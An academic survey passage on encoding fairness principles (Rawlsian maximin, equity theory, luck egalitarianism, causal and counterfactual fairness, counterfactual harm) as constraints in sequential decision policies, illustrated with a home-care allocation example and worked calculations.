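The usual philosophical source for maximin is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that he meant his principles for the "basic structure" of a society, which includes its constitution, legal system and economy. To apply the difference principle, one compares whole economic systems by the lifetime-average income each would bring to typical members of different groups. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the difference principle.

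SCALES compares people's rewards at each step, which is far from Rawls's principle. A closer encoding would maximise the smallest expected lifetime total reward among the groups. Liberties and opportunities could be encoded as constraints, which would give them the priority Rawls wanted.

Neither encoding settles whether the principle should govern the allocation of care. Rawls thought it should not govern how a doctor treats patients, and called maximin "a macro not a micro principle" in a passage that Harsanyi (1975) quotes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, replied that scale is irrelevant, since a whole society must also decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick. He asked what number of people could mark the boundary between micro and macro cases.

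Harsanyi's objection applies directly to a national healthcare subsidy, the kind of decision SCALES uses as its example. Maximin would raise the sickest citizen's welfare from 1 to 1.1 rather than another citizen's from 2 to 9. On Gibson's reading of Rawls, the difference principle sets fair terms between people who produce something together and have an equal initial claim to it, and it cannot be reduced to a formula for distributing goods. Harsanyi's cases would then count against the maximin formula, and so against SCALES, but not against Rawls.

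"Maximin" can mean a criterion for fair distribution or a rule for choice under uncertainty. The rule for choice picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that the criterion and the rule are "two very different things". SCALES uses only the criterion for distribution, since it takes the minimum over people but averages over chance outcomes.

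Adding the minima over time does have the advantage of allowing saving for future generations. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would require zero net saving for them, since technical progress will make them richer anyway and saving would transfer resources from the poorer to the richer. SCALES gives strict priority to the worst-off among people who live at the same time, but it allows trade-offs between times. If each step is a generation, the policy may take 1 from today's worst-off to give 2 to the worst-off of the next generation, as long as the discount factor is above one half.

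### Equity theory and the measurement of contribution

Equity theory comes from psychology. J. Stacy Adams developed it in the 1960s to explain when workers feel unfairly paid. In his account, people compare the ratio of what they get out of a job to what they put in with the same ratio for somebody else. If $B_i$ is person $i$'s benefit and $K_i$ their contribution, the condition is

$$\frac{B_i}{K_i} = \frac{B_j}{K_j}$$

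Paying one worker 400 for 40 hours and another 200 for 20 hours satisfies the equity constraint, because both earn 10 per hour. Adams's theory describes how people perceive fairness, and two colleagues may disagree about what counts as a contribution. A constraint needs a single official measure of contribution, so encoding the theory this way turns a description of people's reactions into a rule for treating them.

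When contributions are already fixed and on record, the difference between two ratios is an ordinary cost, and a pair of thresholds can keep it near zero. If the policy influences contributions, the ratio of two expected totals no longer breaks down into costs per step. One way round this is to set a rate of return $k$ in advance and require

$$|J_{B_i}(\pi) - k\, J_{K_i}(\pi)| \le \epsilon$$

for every person, where $J_{B_i}$ and $J_{K_i}$ are expected total benefit and contribution. This is again a pair of ordinary constraints, but somebody has to choose $k$.

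Someone also has to decide what counts as a contribution. Suppose an employer trains one of two equally able workers, and in eight hours the trained worker produces 80 items while the other produces 40. Equity requires the trained worker to earn twice as much if contribution is measured by output, but equal pay if it is measured by hours. Philosophers disagree in the same way about what makes people deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* notes that some accounts look to the value of a person's contribution and others to effort. Switching to effort may not remove the effects of luck either, since how hard people try may be inseparable from how talented they are.

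In the example, the employer's decision created the difference in output. A constraint on the ratio does not account for this, and it can let the difference grow over time. Suppose two workers contribute 10 and 5, each receives a benefit equal to their contribution, and each unit of benefit adds 0.2 to the next contribution. The contributions become 12 and 6, then 14.4 and 7.2. The ratios stay equal at every step while the gap in contributions grows from 5 to 7.2. To correct for this, an auditor would have to estimate what each worker would have contributed with the same training. This estimate is counterfactual, so the principle would move from the non-causal component to the causal one.

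Equity theory has a more basic problem with people who cannot contribute. As a person's contribution approaches zero, so does the benefit the rule allows them, and at zero the ratio of benefit to contribution is undefined. The theory is therefore a poor guide to home care, where the people who most need visits may be the least able to give anything in return.

In reinforcement learning, "equity" often means something else. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, use it for near-equal outcomes among agents with equal entitlement. They object that a single welfare score doesn't show who is losing, and they constrain a measure that starts from each agent's distance from the average, ignoring small deviations. However, the measure is zero whenever these distances are equal, and with two agents they always are. Two visits for one person and none for the other would therefore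 count as perfectly equitable. They suggest measuring deviations above and below the average separately, which would catch this case.

### Luck egalitarianism and the limit on unchosen attributes

Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off because of something they neither chose nor were to blame for, as Brouwer and Kloeg (2025) explain in *Luck egalitarianism*. In the version that Tan (2008) sets out in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, people should also bear the consequences of their choices.

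The encoding picks an attribute that nobody chooses and limits how far it can help the people who have it. Let $L = 1$ stand for the lucky value, such as being born without a certain illness, and $L = 0$ for the unlucky one. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[B \mid do(L=1)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[B \mid do(L=0)] \le \tau$$

where the effect includes only causal paths that avoid the person's own choices. There is no absolute value, so the limit works in one direction. Suppose expected benefit is 8 for people born healthy and 4 for people born with the illness, and $\tau = 1$. The policy must raise the second figure to at least 7, but it may also raise it to 12. This leaves room for generous compensation, which makes sense if the benefit score misses part of the burden of being ill. If the score is complete, people born healthy are now worse off through no fault of their own, and the constraint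 permits it. It also permits a policy that helps nobody and reduces the healthy group's benefit to 5.

A constraint on listed attributes covers only the luck that those attributes represent. Suppose two people have identical listed attributes and the same risk of malaria, and one of them catches it. The constraint requires nothing in this case. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne would accept this, because he thinks justice requires equal prospects at the start of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most egalitarians want to cancel all the differences that such bad luck causes. They can point to a caste society that assigns babies to castes by a fair lottery. Everybody's initial prospects are equal, but the society does not seem just. The single coin toss in the home-care case also raises the question of whether equal prospects are enough for justice.

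Ronald Dworkin, who gave the first account of luck egalitarianism, distinguished brute luck from option luck. Option luck is the result of a deliberate gamble that a person could have declined. Brute luck is everything else, such as a meteorite hitting a house. Going blind from a genetic condition is brute luck, but if the person had turned down affordable insurance, Dworkin would count the resulting poverty as option luck. A list of attributes would include the genetic condition but miss the insurance, so the model's state would also need to record which options each person had and refused.

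A constraint that leaves out the paths through a person's choices assumes that the designer can tell which variables are choices. In a structural causal model, a decision to smoke has an equation and causes like any other variable, and its causes may include the neighbourhood where the person grew up. Some philosophers consider the principle that anything whose causes are a matter of luck is also a matter of luck. Under that principle, no choice would excuse an inequality, so the constraint would have to cover the total effect, including the paths through choices.

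Even philosophers who reject that principle disagree about what responsibility requires. Brouwer and Kloeg describe a motorcyclist who rides recklessly and has an accident that would have happened anyway. He should bear the cost of his injuries if responsibility depends on choice, because he chose to ride that way, but not if it depends on control, because he could not have prevented the accident. In a causal model, we can check whether he had control by replacing reckless riding with careful riding and recomputing the outcome, but whether the riding counts as a choice depends on a label the designer supplies.

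Because the constraint leaves out those paths, it also sets no limit on how badly a person may suffer for a bad choice. In Elizabeth Anderson's well-known objection, an uninsured driver causes a crash and the ambulance crew leaves him to die because he was at fault. Some luck egalitarians accept this result, while others add a principle about which consequences people should bear. In SCALES, a designer could add a non-causal constraint that guarantees everyone a minimum level of care, whatever they chose.

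Applying the principle also requires information that people may not want to give. Jonathan Wolff objected that a luck-egalitarian welfare system would make claimants prove that they had failed through no fault of their own, for instance that they could not find work when others could. A program that separates choice from luck needs this evidence in its state, so the authority would have to ask for it before deciding who gets a visit.

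## Limiting the effect of a protected attribute on decisions and outcomes

Apart from luck egalitarianism, the causal principles in the SCALES table limit the effect of a protected attribute on a decision or its outcome.

Two policies for the home-care example show why it matters which causal paths a principle counts and whether it applies to averages or to individuals. (They replace the two policies about religion, which had the same names.) The table gives the chance of a visit.

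| | Group 0, in need | Group 0, not in need | Group 1, in need | Group 1, not in need | Rate in group 0 | Rate in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Policy B | 5/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Policy A visits exactly those in need. Policy B makes the same number of visits but gives both groups the same rate.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 is

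$$TE = \mathbb{E}[D \mid do(G=1)] - \mathbb{E}[D \mid do(G=0)]$$

Nothing in the graph influences group, so this equals the difference between the two rates. It is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ under policy A and 0 under policy B.

The direct effect counts only the arrow from group to decision. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, takes job discrimination as his example. An employer on trial has to show that sex or race did not influence hiring directly, whatever influence it had through applicants' qualifications. The court's question in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the case cited earlier, included the condition "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads "the same" as the value that everything else would have had without the change. In the home-care example,

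$$DE = \mathbb{E}[D_{1,\,N_0}] - \mathbb{E}[D_0]$$

where $D_{1,N_0}$ is the decision about someone whom the authority treats as a member of group 1 but whose need is what it would have been in group 0. Under policy A the direct effect is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Under policy B it is $(0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{6}) - 0.5 = \tfrac{1}{6}$.

For the indirect effect, need changes to what it would have been in group 1, while the authority still treats everyone as members of group 0. The effect is $-0.2$ under policy A and $0.4 \times \tfrac{5}{6} - 0.5 = -\tfrac{1}{6}$ under policy B. Policy B has no total effect because its direct preference for group 1 exactly offsets the effect of that group's lower need.

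Pearl points out that the indirect effect can predict what would happen if a law stopped decision-makers from asking about the attribute. If an authority that follows policy B had to treat everyone as it now treats group 0, the visit rate in group 1 would fall from 50% to 33%.

*Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) splits the total effect into the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. This works for policies A and B, but in general it depends on how we measure the indirect effect. For the earlier policy that visits people in group 0 who need care and people in group 1 who do not, the direct and indirect effects are both $-0.2$, but the total effect is 0. The two effects add up to the total only if we measure the indirect effect with everyone treated as members of group 1, which makes it $+0.2$.

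### Effects along chosen paths

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with more paths from group to decision than the two in the home-care graph. A college sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score both directly, for instance through access to coaching, and indirectly, through how well prepared the applicant is. The college may accept the influence of race that passes through preparation but object to the influence that passes through coaching.

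To isolate the second path, we change race and recompute each variable in turn, passing the new value on only along the barred path. In an invented example, an applicant's opportunities are 2 and would have been 4 had she been of the other race. Preparation is ten times opportunities, and the score is preparation plus five times opportunities, so her actual preparation is 20 and her score is $20 + 10 = 30$. If the change passes only along the barred path, preparation stays at 20 and the score becomes $20 + 20 = 40$. If it passes along every path, the score becomes $40 + 20 = 60$. Coaching therefore accounts for 10 of the 30 points she lost because of her race. The college then asks whether it would have decided differently had her score been 40.

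Authors choose which paths to bar before applying the mathematics, and their choices differ. The anti-money-laundering paper treats the direct path as unfair and the path through an intermediate variable as legitimate. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) also counts indirect paths as discriminatory if they pass through a "redlining" attribute, which a decision-maker cannot legally justify using. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a college that might allow the direct path, by considering race as part of affirmative action, but bar race's influence through the test.

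Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, put all these effects into one formula, the path-specific counterfactual effect. SCALES uses it for every causal constraint:

$$PCE_\sigma(x_0 \to x_1 \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x_1|\sigma,\; x_0|\bar\sigma} \mid o\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x_0} \mid o\right]$$

For people whose records show the facts $o$, the effect is their average outcome $Y$ if the cause had the value $x_1$ along the chosen paths $\sigma$ and $x_0$ along all the others, $\bar\sigma$, minus their average outcome if the cause had the value $x_0$ along every path. Both averages use the same background factors, which are those that fit the record.

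If $o$ is empty, the formula gives the total effect when $\sigma$ contains every path, and the direct effect when $\sigma$ is the single arrow from group to decision. If $o$ is everything known about a person and $\sigma$ contains every path, it gives the effect that counterfactual fairness requires to be zero. Wu and colleagues note that the formula also covers the effect along indirect paths for a particular individual, which nobody had studied.

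### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the requirement that a person's decision would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different. For the home-care example it is

$$P(D_{G \leftarrow g} = d \mid G=g, N=n) = P(D_{G \leftarrow g'} = d \mid G=g, N=n)$$

for every decision $d$, every record $(g, n)$ and the other group $g'$. Both sides describe the same people, those whose actual record is $(g, n)$. Only the group in the subscript changes, and need changes along with it wherever group affects need.

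The calculation assumes, as before, that anyone who would need care in group 1 would also need it in group 0. We cannot confirm this assumption about individuals from the figures for the two groups. If the people in group 0 who need care were in group 1, two thirds of them would still need it. The overall chance of a visit for these people would therefore fall from 100% to 67% under policy A, and from 83% to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{6}$, or 72%, under policy B.

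| Actual record | Policy A: own group | Policy A: other group | Policy B: own group | Policy B: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, in need | 100% | 67% | 83% | 72% |
| Group 0, not in need | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Group 1, in need | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Group 1, not in need | 0% | 33% | 17% | 28% |

Policy A fails for two of the four records and policy B fails for all of them, even though policy B has no total effect.

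This bears on a dispute about whether a causal model adds anything to a comparison of rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any rule with equal rates can be turned into a counterfactually fair one. They take the rule's own output as the background factor. That output does not depend on group, so changing the group changes nothing. Applied to policy B, this construction would treat "receives a visit" as a fixed trait of each person and omit need from the model. They acknowledge assuming that they can choose the causal model freely. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that a mathematical construct of this kind is not a cause of anything. If the model has to describe how need actually arises, policy B is a counterexample to Rosenblatt and Witter's claim.

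Counterfactual fairness implies equal rates when nothing influences both group and decision, as explained earlier. An auditor who finds unequal rates can then conclude, without computing any counterfactuals, that a policy is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) makes this point about a famous case in which men's higher overall admission rate largely disappeared within individual departments. By this test, the overall gap would still be unfair, because it includes any effect of sex on the choice of department.

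The facts held fixed must include the person's actual group. Balakrishnan and colleagues list only unprotected attributes in their encoding of individual fairness, whereas Wu and colleagues list both protected and unprotected ones. Under policy B, for example, moving from group 0 to group 1 changes the chance of a visit among people who need care by $-\tfrac{1}{9}$ for those actually in group 0 and by $+\tfrac{1}{6}$ for those actually in group 1. Group 0 makes up 60% of the people in need, so the average change is $0.6 \times (-\tfrac{1}{9}) + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0$. The effects also cancel among people who do not need care. Policy B therefore meets the individual constraint as SCALES encodes it, although group affects the decision for every record.

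### Hiding the attribute and treating similar people similarly

The simplest attempt at fairness is to leave the protected attribute out of the decision, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness. A policy blind to group has one chance of a visit for people in need, $v_1$, and one for everybody else, $v_0$. Its direct effect is always zero. Its total effect is

$$(0.4 v_1 + 0.6 v_0) - (0.6 v_1 + 0.4 v_0) = -0.2\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

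which is zero only if $v_1 = v_0$. The authority would have to ignore need and run a lottery. Under the assumption about individuals made above, counterfactual fairness leads to the same place, because the only policies based on group and need that satisfy it give all four records the same chance. (Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a far more general version.)

In other cases, counterfactual fairness allows useful decisions but requires the decision-maker to know the attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a score for the car is $X = G + U$, where $U$ is the driver's aggressiveness and $G$ is 1 for members of that race (group 1) and 0 for other drivers (group 0). If a driver from each group scores 3, the one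 in group 0 has $U = 3$ and the one in group 1 has $U = 2$. An insurer that doesn't know their race charges them the same. But the driver in group 1 would have scored 2 as a member of group 0 and paid less, so this premium is not counterfactually fair. A premium based on $X - G$ is fair because it depends only on aggressiveness.

The fair insurer charges different amounts to two people with the same car. An auditor who compared them might call this discrimination against group 0. Kusner and colleagues reply that this compares two different people, whereas a counterfactual concerns one person in two situations.

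Like policy B, subtracting $G$ offsets an indirect effect with a direct one. It works for every driver because belonging to group 1 raises everyone's score by the same amount. In the home-care example, group changes the need of only 20% of people, but policy B raises the chance of a visit by one sixth for everyone in group 1, so the offset is correct on average but wrong for each person. Silva notes more generally that this kind of cancellation yields counterfactual fairness only under strong assumptions about the equations.

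Kusner and colleagues also compared the approaches on data about 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades from earlier grades, test scores, race and sex. Leaving out race and sex raised the typical error from 0.873 to 0.894. Two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929. Under the causal model the researchers assumed, the predictions made without race and sex still changed with race. They hardly changed with sex, because sex had little effect on earlier grades or test scores.

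Another common principle is that a rule should treat similar people similarly. Whether a rule satisfies it depends on how similarity is measured. If "similar" means having the same need, policy A satisfies the principle but policy B does not. The insurer could compare drivers by car or by aggressiveness, and only comparing them by aggressiveness leads to the counterfactually fair premium. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls such a measure "notoriously hard to obtain", and notes that counterfactual fairness needs a structural model instead. The paper's own audit needs neither, but it checks only whether the hiring program's decision changes when the stand-ins for a protected attribute in an application are neutralised.

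A still simpler test is to change only the protected attribute in the record and run the program again. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, explain why this does not test counterfactual fairness. Their example is a man of 27 with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of a loan. Changing only "man" to "woman" keeps the income at 65,000, although a woman's job opportunities, and so her income, might well have been different. Policy A would pass this test because its decision never changes when only the group in a record is changed.

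Whether a decision-maker should remove everything the attribute has influenced depends partly on what the record measures. In the insurance case, part of the preference for red cars has nothing to do with accidents. In the home-care case, need is the reason for visiting, and somebody who would have been healthy in another group is still ill in this one. Silva raises the same worry about a business owner whose ethnic background exposes them to local prejudice. The prejudice is unfair, but it still makes the business more likely to fail, and a loan could leave the owner in debt. He suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could spread the cost of failure, so that lenders have options besides refusing the loan or leaving the applicant with the risk.

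Silva also answers an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who describe a law school applicant with a disability that halves her study time. They argue that a counterfactually fair rule would treat her as an average applicant without the disability, even though she is exceptional. Suppose that she and an applicant without the disability both score 160, and that the disability never raises anyone's score. She would have scored at least 160 without the disability, and the other applicant would have scored at most 160 with it. A rule that credits both actual and hypothetical scores therefore ranks her at least as high as the other applicant.

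### What "gender must not affect the decision" can mean

An official who says that gender must not affect the decision could mean any of these requirements. The table applies them to the two policies and to a lottery that selects half the population for a visit.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect is zero | No ($-0.2$) | Yes | Yes |
| Direct effect is zero | Yes | No ($1/6$) | Yes |
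| Policy is blind to group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same need, same chance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactually fair | No | No | Yes |
| Visits that go to people in need | 100% | 90% | 50% |

An authority that wants visits to depend on need has to give up at least one of the listed requirements, and the official's sentence does not indicate which.

The problem remains when the constraints on averages are combined. Suppose the authority treats group 0 as in policy B and visits a random half of group 1. Both rates are 50%, so the total effect is zero. The direct effect of moving from group 0 to group 1 is also zero. But a person in need has a five-sixths chance of a visit in group 0 and a one-half chance in group 1. The direct effect of moving from group 1 to group 0 is $-\tfrac{1}{6}$, so whether a policy passes can depend on which group is used as the starting point.

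Balakrishnan and colleagues compared three of the requirements on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They limited the total effect of race on detention before trial, limited the direct effect, or hid race from the policy. All three reduced the gap in detention rates. Hiding race reduced it most and also lowered reward the most. It is expected to lower reward more than limiting the direct effect does, because blind policies are only some of the policies with no direct effect. It is more surprising that hiding race reduced the gap more than limiting the total effect did, because a strict limit on the total effect would normally remove the gap. A threshold that allowed some effect could explain this.

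### When equal outcomes require unequal treatment

The same constraints can apply to outcomes after the decision. Suppose that half of the people who need care and receive no visits end up in hospital, and everyone else stays out. Policy A then keeps everyone out of hospital, so group has no effect on the outcome, although it has an effect of $-0.2$ on the decision. Policy B provides visits at the same rate in both groups, but one sixth of the people in need in group 0 go without them, and 5% of the group ends up in hospital, compared with nobody in group 1.

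Now suppose there are only enough visits for 40% of the population, or four fifths of those in need. If the authority gives everyone in need the same chance of a visit, 6% of group 0 and 4% of group 1 end up in hospital. To equalise these rates without wasting visits, it must visit five sixths of the people in need in group 0 and three quarters of those in group 1. Both groups then have a hospital rate of 5%, and the total number in hospital is unchanged. But a person in group 1 is now less likely to get a visit than a person with the same need in group 0, because fewer people in group 1 need care.

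Equalising the rates can do more harm if visits are less effective. Suppose that 10% of people in need go to hospital even with visits, and that visits are unlimited. Policy A leaves the hospital rates at 6% for group 0 and 4% for group 1. Visits can't reduce group 0's rate any further, so the authority can equalise the rates only by refusing visits to one in eight of the people in need in group 1, which helps nobody.

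Bian and colleagues illustrate the decision and outcome versions of counterfactual fairness with Nancy, an applicant who scored 59 and would have scored 50 as a man. A fair decision requires her chance of admission to be the same in both cases, while a fair outcome requires her chance of graduating with honours to be the same. The two requirements can conflict if being a man would also have changed how much she gained from the course.

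For the simpler standard that compares people who have the same record but belong to different groups, they conclude that at most one policy is fair in both respects. As in the training-programme example, the common rate of treatment must solve a linear equation, which normally has at most one solution. The exception is when the groups do as well as each other with the treatment and also without it, since any common rate then solves the equation. The home-care example is such a case if one compares people with the same need.

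In Balakrishnan and colleagues' healthcare simulation, the policy with the highest reward subsidised almost every man and no women, because women's care cost the government more. Limiting the effect of gender on people's benefit gave women a higher chance of a subsidy than men and reduced the total reward by about 20%. That result depends on how the simulation scores benefit. Leaving employment aside, an unhealthy person scores 4 without a subsidy and 5 with one, while a healthy person scores 0 either way. The healthier group therefore starts with a lower average benefit, and a constraint on outcomes would direct more subsidies to it.

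## Harm caused by a decision, and unequal harm

The constraints described so far limit how much a person's group can change a decision or its outcome. Whether the decision leaves the person worse off is a separate question. A hospital that gives all patients the same dangerous drug ignores their group, but the drug kills some patients who would have lived without it. An authority that offers visits to only one group discriminates, but if visits never hurt anyone, nobody is worse off than with no visits.

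In the causal constraints of SCALES, the cause is always something about the person, such as gender or an unchosen circumstance. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not define harm, which has to be caused by the decision.

### The counterfactual comparative account

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues turned this into a formula that compares the action with a stated default action, $\bar a$, because doing nothing is not always the natural alternative. For a new drug the default might be a placebo, and for a charge of negligence it might be standard medical practice.

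Let $Y$ measure how well off a person ends up, and let $x$ stand for circumstances that the action cannot affect. The harm that action $a$ did to someone who ended up with $y$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; Y_{\bar a} - y\} \mid A=a,\, X=x,\, Y=y\right]$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is how well off the same person would have been under the default. The maximum leaves out cases in which the default would have been no better. The formula for benefit, $b$, swaps the two terms in the difference. To find the harm to expect before acting, one averages $h$ over the outcomes the action could have.

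Expected benefit and expected harm together account for the whole change in average welfare:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\bar a} \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a,x] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a,x]$$

Each person's change is either a gain, which counts as benefit, or a loss, which counts as harm, so the same average improvement can come from a little benefit and no harm, or from more benefit and some harm.

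Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway, so the survival rate is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so the survival rate is also 0.8. The default is no treatment. Treatment 1 causes no deaths. The allergy is unrelated to the disease, so half of the allergic patients would have survived untreated, and treatment 2 harms $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ of all patients.

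| | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When a patient dies after treatment 2, the formula gives a harm of 0.5, because we cannot tell from the record whether that patient would have survived without treatment. The harm is zero for a patient who dies after treatment 1.

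A doctor who cares only about survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. To express a preference for the harmless one, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm and maximise the harm-penalised utility

$$V = Y - \lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree of harm aversion. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1. If only 16% of patients were allergic, treatment 2 would save 84% and harm 8%, and the doctor would choose it only if $\lambda$ was below 0.5.

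The effect formula that SCALES uses would not distinguish the two treatments, even with treatment as the cause and survival as the outcome. It subtracts one average from another, which gives 0.3 for both. Measuring harm requires finding each person's loss before averaging. Adding the outcome to the facts held fixed could recover the harm in this example, since half of the people who died after treatment 2 would have survived without it. None of the eight principles in the SCALES table does this.

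Instead of using a causal model, a designer might count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. This works until the drugs' effects change. If the manufacturers altered both drugs so that treatment 1 caused the allergic reactions and treatment 2 became harmless, the penalty would still favour treatment 1, now the harmful drug. Richens and colleagues prove that every objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes has this weakness, provided that people's welfare depends enough on outcomes. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best-scoring policy do needless harm, even if the program retrains.

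They also applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The calculation assumes that a single background factor determines how a patient responds at every dose, an assumption no trial can confirm.

### Harm that falls on one group

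In an invented extension of the example, a hospital gives treatment 1 to group 0 and treatment 2 to group 1. The groups are the same size and would respond to each treatment in the same way. Survival is 80% in both groups, so group membership has no effect on the outcome, but all the harm falls on group 1.

A limit on the effect of group on the choice of treatment would rule this policy out, but it would not prevent unequal harm when the same treatment affects the groups differently. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses an example by Mueller and Pearl in which a drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. If every patient gets the drug, sex affects neither the treatment nor the average gain, yet the drug harms only men.

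To limit unequal harm, a designer has to measure harm in each group. Let

$$H_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max\{0,\; Y_{\bar a} - Y\} \mid G = g\right]$$

be the expected harm to members of group $g$ under policy $\pi$. The designer can then require

$$H_g(\pi) \le \eta \;\text{ for every group } g, \qquad |H_1(\pi) - H_0(\pi)| \le \delta$$

The hospital's policy has $H_0 = 0$ and $H_1 = 0.1$. It meets a 5% limit on average harm across the population, but not a 5% limit on harm in each group. Limiting only the gap between groups is not enough, because the hospital could meet that limit by giving everyone treatment 2, which would raise harm in group 0 to 10% without reducing it in group 1. If there is only enough of treatment 1 for half the patients, the hospital can allocate it by lottery, which makes harm 5% in each group and leaves total harm unchanged.

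Once the expected harm $\bar h(s,a)$ of each action in each state is known, these limits can be written as constraints in a constrained MDP. The cost for group $g$ is $\mathbf{1}[G=g]\,\bar h(S,A)/p_g$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the population. Calculating $\bar h$ requires the causal model, but the planner can then treat harm like any other cost.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) proposes a penalty instead of a limit. It sums the harm to individuals and adds a fixed amount if any group's average harm exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. This rule is less sensitive to harm to a large group. If group 1 made up 90% of the hospital's patients, the population average would be 9%, and group 1 would exceed it by only one percentage point, although the gap between the groups would still be ten points.

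Several recent papers use "no harm" for a condition on groups rather than individuals. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) chooses which power plants should install pollution scrubbers, and rules out policies under which one subgroup gains while another loses. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), a set of classifiers does no harm if its loss in each group is no greater than that of a baseline classifier. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) sets a threshold for each group on a score that predicts adverse outcomes. Treatment 2 would do no harm by a standard based on group averages, since it raises survival from 50% to 80% in any group that receives it.

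### What survival rates reveal about harm

The figures of 0 and 0.1 for the two treatments depend on knowing how each treatment works. Survival rates alone are consistent with many other figures. The people whom a treatment harms would survive without it and die with it. They cannot outnumber the 50% who would survive untreated, or the 20% who die under treatment, so harm is at most 0.2. It could also be zero, because everyone who dies under treatment might have died anyway. In general, if $p_{\bar a}$ is the survival rate under the default and $p_a$ the rate under the treatment,

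$$\max(0,\; p_{\bar a} - p_a) \;\le\; P(Y_{\bar a}=1,\, Y_a=0) \;\le\; \min(p_{\bar a},\; 1 - p_a)$$

Even a perfect trial of both treatments would give the same range of harm, 0 to 0.2, for each of the hospital's two groups. The gap in harm between the groups could therefore be anything up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

A regulator who wants to be certain that harm stays within a limit has to assume the worst case. If the limit is 5% and the worst case is 20%, the hospital could treat only a quarter of its patients, whichever treatment it used. Survival would be 57.5% instead of 80%, and most patients would not get treatment 1, which in fact harms nobody.

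Better information about patients can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a test could identify the half of patients who would survive untreated. Under treatment 2, 80% of this half survive, so the treatment harms the remaining 20%. It cannot harm the other patients, who would have died anyway, so total harm is exactly 0.1. Under treatment 1, everyone in the first half survives, so harm is zero. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the figures for men and women are also exact, but only because it combines a trial with data on what patients chose for themselves. Scauda and colleagues note that such data rarely give an exact figure in practice.

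Assumptions can also narrow the range. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to choose from it. The system does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist. They first assume that removing wrong answers never turns an expert's right choice into a wrong one. Harm then occurs only when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer, so researchers can measure harm from experts' unaided choices before anyone uses the system.

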